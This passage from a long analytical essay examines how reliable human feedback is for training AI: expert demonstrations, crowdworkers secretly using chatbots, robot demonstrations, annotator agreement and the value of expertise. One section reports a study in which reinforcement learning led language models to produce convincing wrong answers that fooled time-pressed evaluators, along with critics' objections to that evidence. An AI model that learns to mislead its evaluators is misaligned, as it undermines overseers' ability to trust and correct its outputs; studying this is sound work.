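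By 2024, the Chinese company Baichuan had largely stopped asking annotators to write from scratch. *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes annotators ranking several drafts from a model and rewriting the best one only if it fell short. For tasks that need expertise or creativity, Lin, Yang and colleagues considered it unrealistic and uneconomical to expect annotators always to produce good answers. They instead collected good human writing, such as exemplary essays and popular posts, and had a language model write a prompt to fit each piece. This let them choose among finished texts that people had written.

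Lin and colleagues also suspected that a mixture of styles in the training data could harm a model, so they added descriptions of the style to the prompts. If one answer is brief and another is long, the prompt then accounts for the difference. They also warn that demonstrations of hard reasoning can harm a model if they give the right solution but leave out the approaches people tried along the way.

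### Professionals' work beside that of current models

Crowdworkers and contractors set a low standard, so newer tests use professionals. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, to write requests based on their real work and supply the finished product. The tasks took an average of 7 hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professionals' work with AI models' work, without being told which was which.

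These graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as the contractors who compared chatbot answers for InstructGPT. Extra time and expertise did not produce unusually high agreement, although the work was also much harder to judge.

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, including animated videos, game development and architecture. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether an AI agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. Scale Labs reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time.

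Most of that agreement could be due to chance. When the index came out, the best agent passed only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed a random 3% would have agreed 94% of the time.

The two tests give very different pictures of how often the human work was better:

| Test | Model | Professional's work better |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.4% |
| GDPval, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 15.1% |
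| Remote Labor Index, 2025 | Best agent at launch | 97.5% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 93.7% |
| Remote Labor Index, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 84.2% |

The second GDPval figure comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), and the Remote Labor Index figures come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The published figures show how often the model won or tied, and the table gives the remainder, so a tie counts in the model's favour.

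GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 85% of comparisons in one test and 6% of projects in the other, probably mostly because the tests used different kinds of work. Patwardhan and colleagues gave models all the information they needed in the request, but acknowledge that professionals often have to find out for themselves what a task involves. They also left out work that depends on specialised software or on talking to other people.

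Because graders make mistakes, the 15.1% doesn't establish that professionals still did better work on about one task in seven. If one of the two pieces is always better and graders make independent mistakes, 71% agreement implies that each grader is wrong about 18% of the time. Such graders would prefer the professional's work in about 18% of comparisons even if the model's were better every time. The published rate is lower, perhaps because ties count for the model or because the newer comparisons were easier.

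Graders may also have recognised the models. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who dislikes AI writing could have marked it down for that reason.

Neither test measures how uniform professionals are. Each task has only one human version, so a poor human result may come from a weak professional or from a task that models happen to do well. The GDPval tasks went through an average of five reviews, with revisions between them, so the human work was probably more polished than most demonstrations that developers commission.

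Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A developer who pays a professional to demonstrate a well-specified document may get something no better than a current model's draft, but the professional's version is more likely to be worth having when the project is long or loosely described.

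### When a chatbot writes the human answer

Developers who pay for human writing don't always get it. Crowdworkers earn a fixed sum for each task, and a chatbot can write a fluent answer in seconds. Researchers have tried to estimate how often this happens on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a similar website aimed at academic studies:

| Period | Platform and task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|
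| Mid-2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33% to 46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 33% to 35% |
| May to July 2025 | Prolific, three behavioural studies | About 9% |
| July to August 2025 | Prolific, privacy survey | 8% |
| July to August 2025 | Mechanical Turk, privacy survey | 84% |

The first estimate is from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and the next is from *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023). Both papers used software that classifies text as human or AI-written. The 9% comes from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, which checked whether 928 participants had pressed enough keys to have typed their answers. The newest figures come from Xu and Malkin's *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026).

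The steep fall in the estimates for Prolific after 2023 may partly reflect changes in the tasks and methods. Workers in 2023 had to summarise scientific abstracts, which is tedious for most people and easy for a chatbot, while later participants answered survey questions, often about themselves. In July 2023, the software classed 9% of summaries as AI-written even when the worker had not copied any text, and some of these may have been false alarms.

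In a survey of about 800 people, nearly a third of the Prolific users who took part said they had used a chatbot in some of their survey work, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This share is higher than the 8% and 9%, but the figures can all be correct because it counts people who had ever used a chatbot this way, while the lower figures describe participants in particular studies.

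Xu and Malkin gave a short survey about drones and privacy to about 50 people on each platform, and ran three variations with about 50 more people in each. They recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. They suspected AI use if someone copied the survey's text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people on Prolific and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk. With so few people, the true rate for Prolific could be from about 3% to 19%.

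The method can miss people who retype a chatbot's answer and wrongly flag people who paste in text they wrote themselves in a separate document. The Mechanical Turk rate may also reflect fraud more than the behavior of ordinary workers, since 41% of participants there came from closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific.

The suspected answers were longer, with a median of 31 words compared with 12 for the others on a question about how drone operators should handle personal data. They covered more topics but resembled one another more (an average similarity of 0.54 compared with 0.35, on a measure where identical meanings score 1). When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected participants named a scientist, and Alan Turing came up six times. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist.

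Some of these contrasts may reflect the platforms, since the published counts imply that 41 of the 46 suspected participants were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. The platform difference matters most for the multiple-choice questions. Chatbots answer one easy comprehension question correctly, but only 67% of suspected participants did, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that people pasted in the written answers and then clicked through the rest without much care. A project that collects both demonstrations and ratings from such workers could get fluent demonstrations and near-random ratings.

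AI-written demonstrations are hard to catch by grading, because many of them are good. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, participants who had outsourced their answers scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Uniformity can also be a misleading sign of quality, because answers from one chatbot will look consistent. A developer who misses these answers is paying human rates to train a model to imitate an existing one, including its mistakes.

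The damage is greatest when the developer wants to learn what people think. In the drone survey, about 30% of the participants who were not suspected wanted operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of those who were. If the developer only wants a correct summary, a worker who checks and improves a chatbot's draft may do a better job than one who writes from scratch, but the developer should record the result as an edit.

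Simple measures to stop participants from using AI have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked Prolific participants not to use it, they detected no use among 50 people, though the drop from four could be due to chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy.

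Researchers who notice AI-written answers don't always remove them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen answers they thought were AI-written. Of those 44, 57% had excluded such answers and 14% had kept them without special treatment. The other 56 researchers may have had honest workers, or may have failed to recognize AI-written answers.

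### Skilled and unskilled robot operators

Robot demonstrations have a clearer test of quality, because the trained robot either completes the task or doesn't. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) used this test in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, which introduced the robomimic datasets. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations. For most of these tasks, six operators of varying skill also gave 50 each.

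Every demonstration was successful, and the mixed group supplied 50% more of them than the expert did. But robots trained on the mixed group's demonstrations tended to do worse on the harder tasks. The mixed group included weaker operators and also a wider range of individual habits, so the researchers compared equal numbers of demonstrations from better and worse operators. Robots trained on the better operators' demonstrations were generally more successful.

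Demonstrations that succeed individually can fail as training data when a model averages them. Suppose a robot has to carry a mug past a laptop. Half the operators pass 20 cm to the left of it and half pass 20 cm to the right. A simple model trained to minimise squared error will learn the average movement, which no operator demonstrated and which goes straight over the laptop. If 70% of operators go right, the average is 8 cm to the right, which may still be too close.

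Newer models can represent several possible movements and choose one, which avoids this mistake. But operators also differ in ways that nothing in the scene explains, such as pausing to think. The demonstrations then pair the same situation with different actions, and nothing indicates which one the robot should copy.

Language models normally learn the probability of each next word. They can therefore produce poor answers about as often as the demonstrators did, or switch from one writer's style to another's, rather than blend two answers into a meaningless average.

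Demonstrations can be too uniform, however. If every operator follows exactly the same path, the robot has no example of how to recover after drifting off it. Ideally, demonstrations cover many situations but handle each one consistently. Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) argue in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* that developers should consider both consistency and coverage.

Developers can also filter demonstrations after collecting them. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration helps or hurts the trained robot's performance, and keeps those that help most. On robomimic tasks, it matched the best existing results with less than a third of the data. Because the method selects demonstrations by their effect on the robot, it can remove a successful one that conflicts with the others. The developer must first train a robot and watch it perform to know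 which demonstrations to discard.

### Telling operators what the robot has not understood

Filtering cannot add what operators left out. Someone guiding a robot arm with a full mug may concentrate on keeping it upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, point out that the robot can't tell whether this person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy to be careful. Their model of the demonstrator shows why:

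P(demonstration) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …)

Each φ measures one feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop. The matching θ is how much the person cares about that feature, and β is how consistently the person's movements reflect that concern. The demonstrations depend only on the product of β and θ. If the product is zero, the person may not care about the feature or may not have been paying attention, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't show which is true.

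The method therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot names one of these features (for instance, it says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop) and asks for more examples.

To test whether this helps, Merker and colleagues had 12 people physically guide a real robot arm carrying a mug. All knew the four goals: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid both the laptop and people. Each person gave three new demonstrations on each of two tasks under three conditions, in which the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, showed its current behaviour before asking, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed starting set and measured how much the learned goals improved, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best movements in the test set.

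| Request | How the new examples were weighted | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | Equally on all features | −0.018 |
| Robot shows its behaviour | Equally on all features | −0.016 |
| Robot names the feature | Equally on all features | −0.017 |
| Robot names the feature | Mainly on the named feature | +0.021 |

The main result is a statistically significant difference between the last row and the first two. But the third row shows that the explanation alone brought no gain. The improvement appeared only when the learning algorithm also assumed that people had attended to the named feature. When the researchers applied that assumption to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

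The explanations changed people's demonstrations. Participants mostly said they had emphasised the named feature, and they controlled the other features less tightly. The new examples were therefore less informative about those other features, which explains why equal weighting failed. After watching the robot's behaviour, by contrast, people often misjudged which feature it had failed to learn.

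An explanation is therefore useful partly because the developer can use it to interpret the demonstration. In this study the robot always named the right feature, which it won't always do in practice. The gain was also only about 2% of the scale. Five participants preferred the explanations, five preferred to see the robot's behaviour, and two preferred no guidance. Their reported workload did not differ significantly between the conditions.

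### The effort of showing and choosing

If people struggle to demonstrate everything at once, a robot could ask them to choose between two movements instead. The same researchers tried this in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), where twelve new participants compared simulated movements of the arm. Both these participants and the people who had guided the real arm were told which feature the robot was unsure about. The researchers compared the two groups' reported workload using the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire on which higher scores mean more demanding work.

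| Workload | Choosing | Demonstrating |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall | 17.4 | 24.2 |
| Overall, without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Choosing was far less physically demanding than demonstrating, and this difference was statistically significant. Physical demand accounts for about two-thirds of the overall difference between the tasks, which was not significant. But with only 12 people in each group, the study can't show that the two tasks are equally tiring. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from about 4 points in favour of demonstrating to 18 in favour of choosing.

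The groups also did different amounts of work. People choosing answered ten questions for each task, while people demonstrating moved the arm three times. The questionnaire measured how the whole session felt, not the effort of each choice or demonstration. The main saving also doesn't apply to text, because writing an answer takes little physical effort.

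## How reliability falls as tasks get harder

A judgment can be hard for at least three reasons. The options may be almost equally good, as when two correct answers about treating a nosebleed differ only by a comma. The criterion may be unclear, as when an annotator has to compare a two-line answer with a full page and nobody has said whether shorter is preferable. Or the annotator may have no way to check the answer. Advice to tilt the head back during a nosebleed is plainly wrong, but it is hard to judge for anyone who doesn't know first aid.

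When two options are nearly equal, a developer can collect more votes or record a tie. If the criterion is unclear, the developer needs to write a better rule. If raters lack the knowledge to judge, the developer can bring in an expert or give the raters a reference book or more time. Asking the same people again helps to identify near-equal options, because people often switch between them, but in the other two cases they may repeat the same answer.

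### Options that are close in quality

Combining the Bradley-Terry model with the agreement formula for independent errors shows how agreement falls as answers get closer:

| Quality gap | One annotator picks the better answer | Two annotators agree | Votes needed for a majority to be right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 27 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 7 |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 1 |

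An agreement rate therefore depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the annotators. If half the pairs in a batch are 0.5 points apart and half are 3 points apart, annotators will agree 72% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors did. If the developer drops the close pairs, the same annotators will agree 91% of the time.

The model measures quality gaps relative to the annotators' noise, so different gaps can produce the same agreement rate. If a second group of annotators is half as sensitive to quality as the first, its members will agree with each other on 61% of pairs that are two points apart, the same rate as the first group on pairs one point apart. A developer therefore has to give both groups the same pairs to compare them.

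Real choices between close options are unstable too. People repeated only 59% of their slight preferences in the three-day retest, and many of the pairs that Bansal and colleagues studied were tied in one form of feedback but not the other. Settling such pairs by vote is expensive and often pointless, because picking the worse answer loses little when the two are close. If the aim is just to pick the better answer, going from one vote to three improves the result by an average of 0.03 points per pair when the answers are half a point apart, compared with 0.16 points when they are two points apart.

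### Criteria that people read differently

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes-or-no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 published political science studies. The three researchers, all PhD students, each labelled 100 texts per study. They followed the same written instructions and did not discuss difficult cases.

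Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. It averaged 0.61 in the seven more reliable studies and 0.28 in the other seven. Some gap was inevitable because the researchers sorted the studies by alpha. Rare labels also lowered some of the alphas. Coders agreed 90% of the time about commercial issues and 72% about gun control, yet alpha was slightly lower for commercial issues (0.37 against 0.41). But raw agreement also differed, averaging 87% in the more reliable half and 75% in the other. Judging from the published rate for emotive rhetoric, all three coders agreed on only 30 of the 100 texts, compared with about 25 if they had tossed coins.

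Texts that divided the AI models or the PhD students also tended to divide crowdworkers. The researchers recruited 165 crowdworkers, who each labelled the ten texts on which AI models had agreed most and the ten on which they had agreed least. Two workers were about 14 percentage points more likely to disagree on a text from the second group. They were also about 10 points more likely to disagree on texts that had split the PhD students than on texts on which the students were unanimous. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the texts or the instructions. However, some of the texts may have divided people because they were easy to misread, as trick questions are.

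Rewriting the instructions is a better test of ambiguity. For one task, on an adversary's domestic politics, the researchers added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Alpha rose from 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had written the new rules themselves, so they may have shared an understanding that the rules didn't spell out. But several AI models that had only the written rules reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders.

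A rule can also raise agreement without improving the labels. Counting a keyword or answering "no" in every doubtful case gives perfectly repeatable labels, but Nakamura and colleagues warn that such shortcuts may no longer capture the concept being labeled.

In a pilot for *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked ten people whether German TikTok comments were anti-immigrant, and kappa was only 0.175. The criterion was unclear, and annotators were inconsistent about where criticism of immigration policy became hostility to immigrants. The researchers then asked separately whether each comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. With new annotators, alpha was 0.49 in a second pilot and 0.43 in the main round. The new questions probably helped, but the researchers had also removed two of the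 eight new annotators, one of them for disagreeing with the rest.

Annotators agreed more about whether a comment mentioned immigrants than about how it portrayed them. The strictest annotator labelled 37% of comments anti-immigrant, and the most lenient 17.5%. Both gave that label to about 6% of comments supporting the far-right party AfD, but for comments about welfare and economic competition, their rates were 65% and 21%. A clearer rule about welfare comments might remove this difference, but correcting for each annotator's overall harshness would not.

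An expert then relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 96.3% of the 81 comments that the crowd had labelled unanimously, but on only 71.8% of the 39 where the crowd had split. When three annotators split two to one, each agrees with the majority two-thirds of the time on average, so the expert agreed with the majority on the split comments about as often as an annotator did. A narrow majority is therefore weak evidence of what an expert would say. The crowd was not necessarily wrong, though. One comment that divided the annotators translates as "the AfD is against criminal Ukrainians", and both readings seem defensible.

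### Answers that annotators can't check

An annotator who can't check an answer can still judge how convincing it looks. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, recruited high school graduates to judge AI answers to entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, which most of them could not solve. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct verdict. Five groups of 25 saw different explanations. The published results imply these rates:

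| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

People who saw only the answer did not clearly beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Even the best groups were wrong about 40% of the time.

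Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The second claim goes too far. Participants who saw the full reasoning gave just as many correct verdicts, and were much more willing to accept right answers but hardly more willing to accept wrong ones. Each acceptance rate is based on fewer than 100 judgments, so most of the differences between groups could be due to chance.

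Time pressure can leave people in a similar position even when they have the skills to check. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with an AI arguing for one of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests. The researchers compared each AI before and after reinforcement learning:

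| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model made for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time when choosing between two options, which is worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so the errors did not come from less effort.

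These results show that persuasive wrong answers can fool people in a hurry, but they are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. The ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* reports that the training software cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model was never given the passages, so the AI could learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When the critics fixed these problems and used a newer model, training with the general reward model raised the newer model's accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation.

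The program results also show that agreement can stay high when evaluators can't check the work properly. Evaluators' judgments correlated at 0.63 with each other, but only at 0.49 with whether the program worked. If their errors had been independent, their judgments would have correlated with each other at only about 0.24, which is 0.49 squared. They must have made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they relied on a few simple tests.

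People's confidence did little to reveal such mistakes. Readers approved more wrong answers with complete confidence after the model was trained with reinforcement learning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people making decisions with AI advice had an average confidence of 5.8 out of 7 when the advice was right and 5.7 when it was wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone did.

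Mistakes in technical work may also occur where checking is hardest. In *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), expert referees graded AI solutions to unpublished research problems in mathematics. They often reported that the AI systems had worked through routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the most difficult ones. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that in the third batch, a wrong proof could score lower than a blank page, to account for the time referees lose reading it.

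AI-written criticisms can help annotators find flaws in answers, but annotators still miss many. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), annotators looked for flaws that other people had deliberately put into answers. They found 27% of them on their own and 45% with the AI's criticisms. Newer models may write better criticisms, but annotators still have to judge whether each one is correct.

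### When the expert's solution is wrong

Developers often check answers to hard problems against an expert's solution, which is a kind of demonstration. If the expert has made a mistake, a grader who trusts the solution will mark correct answers wrong.

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physicists, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, but the researchers had at first marked several of those answers wrong. When they and the experts looked more closely, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and the model's answer was correct in all these cases.

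Disagreements between the model and the expert prompted this check, so it could have missed a mistake they both made. Two long calculations are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by accident, but they could share a faulty assumption.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics tests and sort 308 errors by cause. The physicists traced 194 to flawed questions or reference solutions, 95 to automatic graders and 19 to the AI model. In four of the tests, they audited only questions on which graders had rejected all of the model's answers, where faulty solutions are especially common. But they audited the other two without regard to the model's answers, and still found flaws in 30 of 50 questions in one and 21 of 56 in the other.

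At least one of these flaws was an omission rather than a mistake in physics. The question asked for an energy without giving a convention needed to calculate it, and two reasonable conventions gave answers that differed by a factor of four. A reviewer might have blamed the disagreement on a difficult calculation, but the question needed to be rewritten.

### Does difficulty hurt every channel equally?

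The usual argument for comparisons is that judging is easier than producing. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* with 32 graduates and five sets of 64 multiple-choice exam questions. In one task, people answered from scratch. In another, they assessed two other people's worked answers before giving their own. The researchers also combined answers by majority vote so that both methods took about the same total work, including writing the answers that people assessed.

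| Exam | Answering, one person | Judging, one person | Answering, by vote | Judging, by vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49% | 58% | 56% | 61% |
| Maths | 66% | 83% | 82% | 87% |
| Chinese | 72% | 79% | 80% | 84% |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 75% | 78% | 77% |
| Civil service | 70% | 84% | 84% | 85% |

On average, judging had an advantage over answering of about 11 percentage points for one person, but only 3 at equal effort. If people have to write the answers, a developer gains little by asking someone else to judge them. If a model supplies the answers cheaply, the 11-point figure is more relevant. Judging took about as long as answering in maths and less time in the other subjects.

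English had the lowest scores but not the largest gain, so the advantage did not simply grow with difficulty. The researchers also tried harder questions, with answers from an AI model. On an exam for English majors, people scored 34% alone and 67% after seeing two answers from the stronger of two models. That model scored 66% by itself, so people did barely better than if they had accepted its answers. The margin was somewhat larger on hard maths questions, where people scored 69% and the model 63%.

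Self-reported confidence was also a misleading guide to which subject people answered more accurately. When answering alone, people got more of the hard maths questions right than the hard English ones (44% against 34%), but were much less confident about the maths (2.2 out of 5 against 3.2). A developer who sent only low-confidence answers for checking would have checked maths answers more often, even though the English answers were more likely to be wrong.

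Other contrasts between the channels have weaker support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Judging exam answers is easier than producing them | Measured with one group of people; the advantage is small at equal effort |
| Items that are hard to place on a scale hurt ratings more than comparisons | Measured by Kiritchenko and Mohammad, for words and short phrases |
| Editors agree less when an error has many good fixes | Measured by Bryant and Ng, but only within editing |
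| Judging stays easier than producing for long, open-ended work | Argued, mostly by analogy with simpler tasks |
| Difficulty hurts edits less than demonstrations, because a draft gives people a start | Only argued; a convincing draft could also mislead them |

None of these studies had the same people rate, compare, edit and demonstrate at several levels of difficulty. Developers can plausibly spot a failed demonstration more easily than an uninformed label, but this hasn't been measured either. Someone who can't solve a problem will often submit a blank or visibly incomplete answer, while someone who can't judge an answer can still click a button and produce a label that looks like any other.

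## What annotator expertise changes

Experts can be right more often than laypeople but agree with one another less, even though developers pay extra for them expecting more of both. In the first aid survey by Dunne and colleagues, 83% of the public and 64% of emergency department staff got the technique for nosebleeds wrong. If they judged the chatbot's bad answer by what they believed, two members of the public would agree 72% of the time, and two members of staff only 54%. The staff are right about twice as often, but they agree less because fewer of them share the common mistake.

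Expertise matters less on easy items. The expert who relabelled German TikTok comments for Hakimi and colleagues agreed with 96% of the crowd's unanimous labels. Good machine translations are harder to judge because their mistakes are often subtle.

### Translators and crowdworkers

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators and crowdworkers judge the same news translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. They compared ten translations in each of two language pairs, two or three of them human. Three professionals from a pool of six marked the errors in each passage, and the researchers counted five points for most major errors and one for most minor ones. Crowdworkers and three professionals from a second pool of six scored each passage from 0 to 6. The table shows how the human translations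 ranked among the ten.

| Human translation | Crowd, scoring | Professionals, scoring | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, translator A | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| English to German, translator B | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| English to German, translator P | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| Chinese to English, translator A | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Chinese to English, translator B | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

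Professionals who marked errors and professionals who only gave scores both ranked every human translation above every machine translation, and they ranked the human translations in the same order. Error marking therefore can't explain why the professionals differed from the crowd.

Based on the published averages, the rank correlation between the crowd's scores and the professionals' was 0.94 for English to German but only 0.34 for Chinese to English. The professionals' averages spanned 1.84 points for English to German and 0.45 for Chinese to English, so the crowd may have noticed large differences in quality and missed small ones. Some of the crowd's errors were probably random, since each passage received one crowd score but three professional ones.

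The professionals produced a clear ranking even though they didn't agree closely on individual passages. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports agreement between error annotators of 0.584 for English to German and 0.412 for Chinese to English. Much of the random disagreement averages out over more than 1,400 passages.

A more recent study found that professionals also mark many more errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, compared three groups who judged one human and seven machine translations from English to Russian:

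| Annotators | Median minutes per passage | Average errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| WMT's own annotators | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Bilingual evaluators, no translation degree required | 2.5 | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 | 4.66 |

WMT's annotators ranked the human translation third for overall quality, while the professionals ranked it narrowly first. The professionals rated it best for fluency but third for accuracy, behind two machine translations.

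Professional training may not be the main reason for these differences, because the professionals also spent more time on each passage and used a more detailed error scheme. The bilingual evaluators used the same scheme as WMT's annotators, yet they marked five times as many errors. About two-thirds of the increase from 0.65 to 4.66 therefore didn't require a translation degree, and careful selection and extra time probably explain much of it. Annotators who mark more errors also aren't necessarily more accurate. The professionals didn't mark 35% of the errors that the bilingual evaluators found, and these could be false alarms by the bilingual evaluators or oversights by the professionals.

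Most of the researchers work for Yandex, a Russian technology company whose system was one of the eight. That system came fifth for overall quality with both WMT's annotators and the professionals, so there is no sign that the new method favoured it on this measure.

Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured how often different annotators agreed with a professional about which of two Russian translations was better. Other professionals agreed 75.3% of the time. Bilingual raters without translation training agreed 68.0% of the time when they saw the translations side by side, and 65.0% when they judged them one at a time. WMT's annotators agreed only 42.7% of the time, probably because they marked so few errors that many pairs tied.

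The gap of about seven points between professionals and bilingual raters is modest and may overstate the value of expertise. The test treats professionals' judgments as correct, which favours people with the same training. If translators share a taste for freer phrasing, a bilingual reader who prefers a literal version will count as wrong. The two groups were closer still on individual errors, where the overlap with a professional's marks was 45.5 out of 100 for other professionals and 42.8 for bilingual raters working side by side.

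Professionals miss errors too. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), when translators working from Chinese to English saw two translations side by side, they marked many accuracy errors they had left unmarked when they saw one translation at a time.

### Experts, crowdworkers and AI models on empathy

In a study of empathy, experts also agreed with one another more than crowdworkers did, but their judgments were further from the opinions of the people who had asked for support. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected judgments of 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another responded. Three communication experts, three AI models and a varying number of crowdworkers answered 21 questions from four sets, including one on how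 far the supporter validated the other person's emotions.

Krippendorff's alpha had a median of 0.55 among the experts and 0.60 among the AI models. The researchers also used weighted kappa to compare the groups:

| Who was compared | Median weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 |
| One AI model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) with the experts' median rating | 0.60 |
| Crowdworkers with the experts' median rating | 0.33 |

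The first two rows make the AI model look slightly better than it was, because a median of three ratings is easier to match than a single rating. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a fourth expert as reliable as the others would have a kappa of about 0.68 with the median. The AI model still agreed with the experts far more than the crowdworkers did.

Experts agreed most about visible behaviour. Their median kappa was 0.69 on whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, but 0.29 on whether a response communicated an understanding of the person's feelings.

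Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations where the experts thought the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated those emotions or shown understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way.

One set of nine questions asked how a response would make the person feel, such as whether they would feel understood. The experts agreed well on all nine, with median kappas of 0.55 or higher. But the researchers report that on six of them, crowdworkers came closer than experts to the ratings of the people who had received the responses, which are the most direct test of these questions. The median kappa with recipients' ratings was 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts.

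Kumar and colleagues suggest that support seekers and crowdworkers may both have rated generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar without any shared insight. This is possible because strict ratings lower weighted kappa even when the rater ranks the responses correctly. A rank correlation would show whether the experts were merely stricter or had misjudged which responses helped. In either case, a developer should choose annotators to suit the aim. Experts can better judge whether a response follows a theory of good support, but their ratings are a poor substitute for asking users how they felt.

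### Three psychiatrists with one rubric

Experts can also disagree badly with one another. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers to invented messages about mental health problems. They practised together for 90 minutes before rating the answers on a shared rubric with eight five-point scales.

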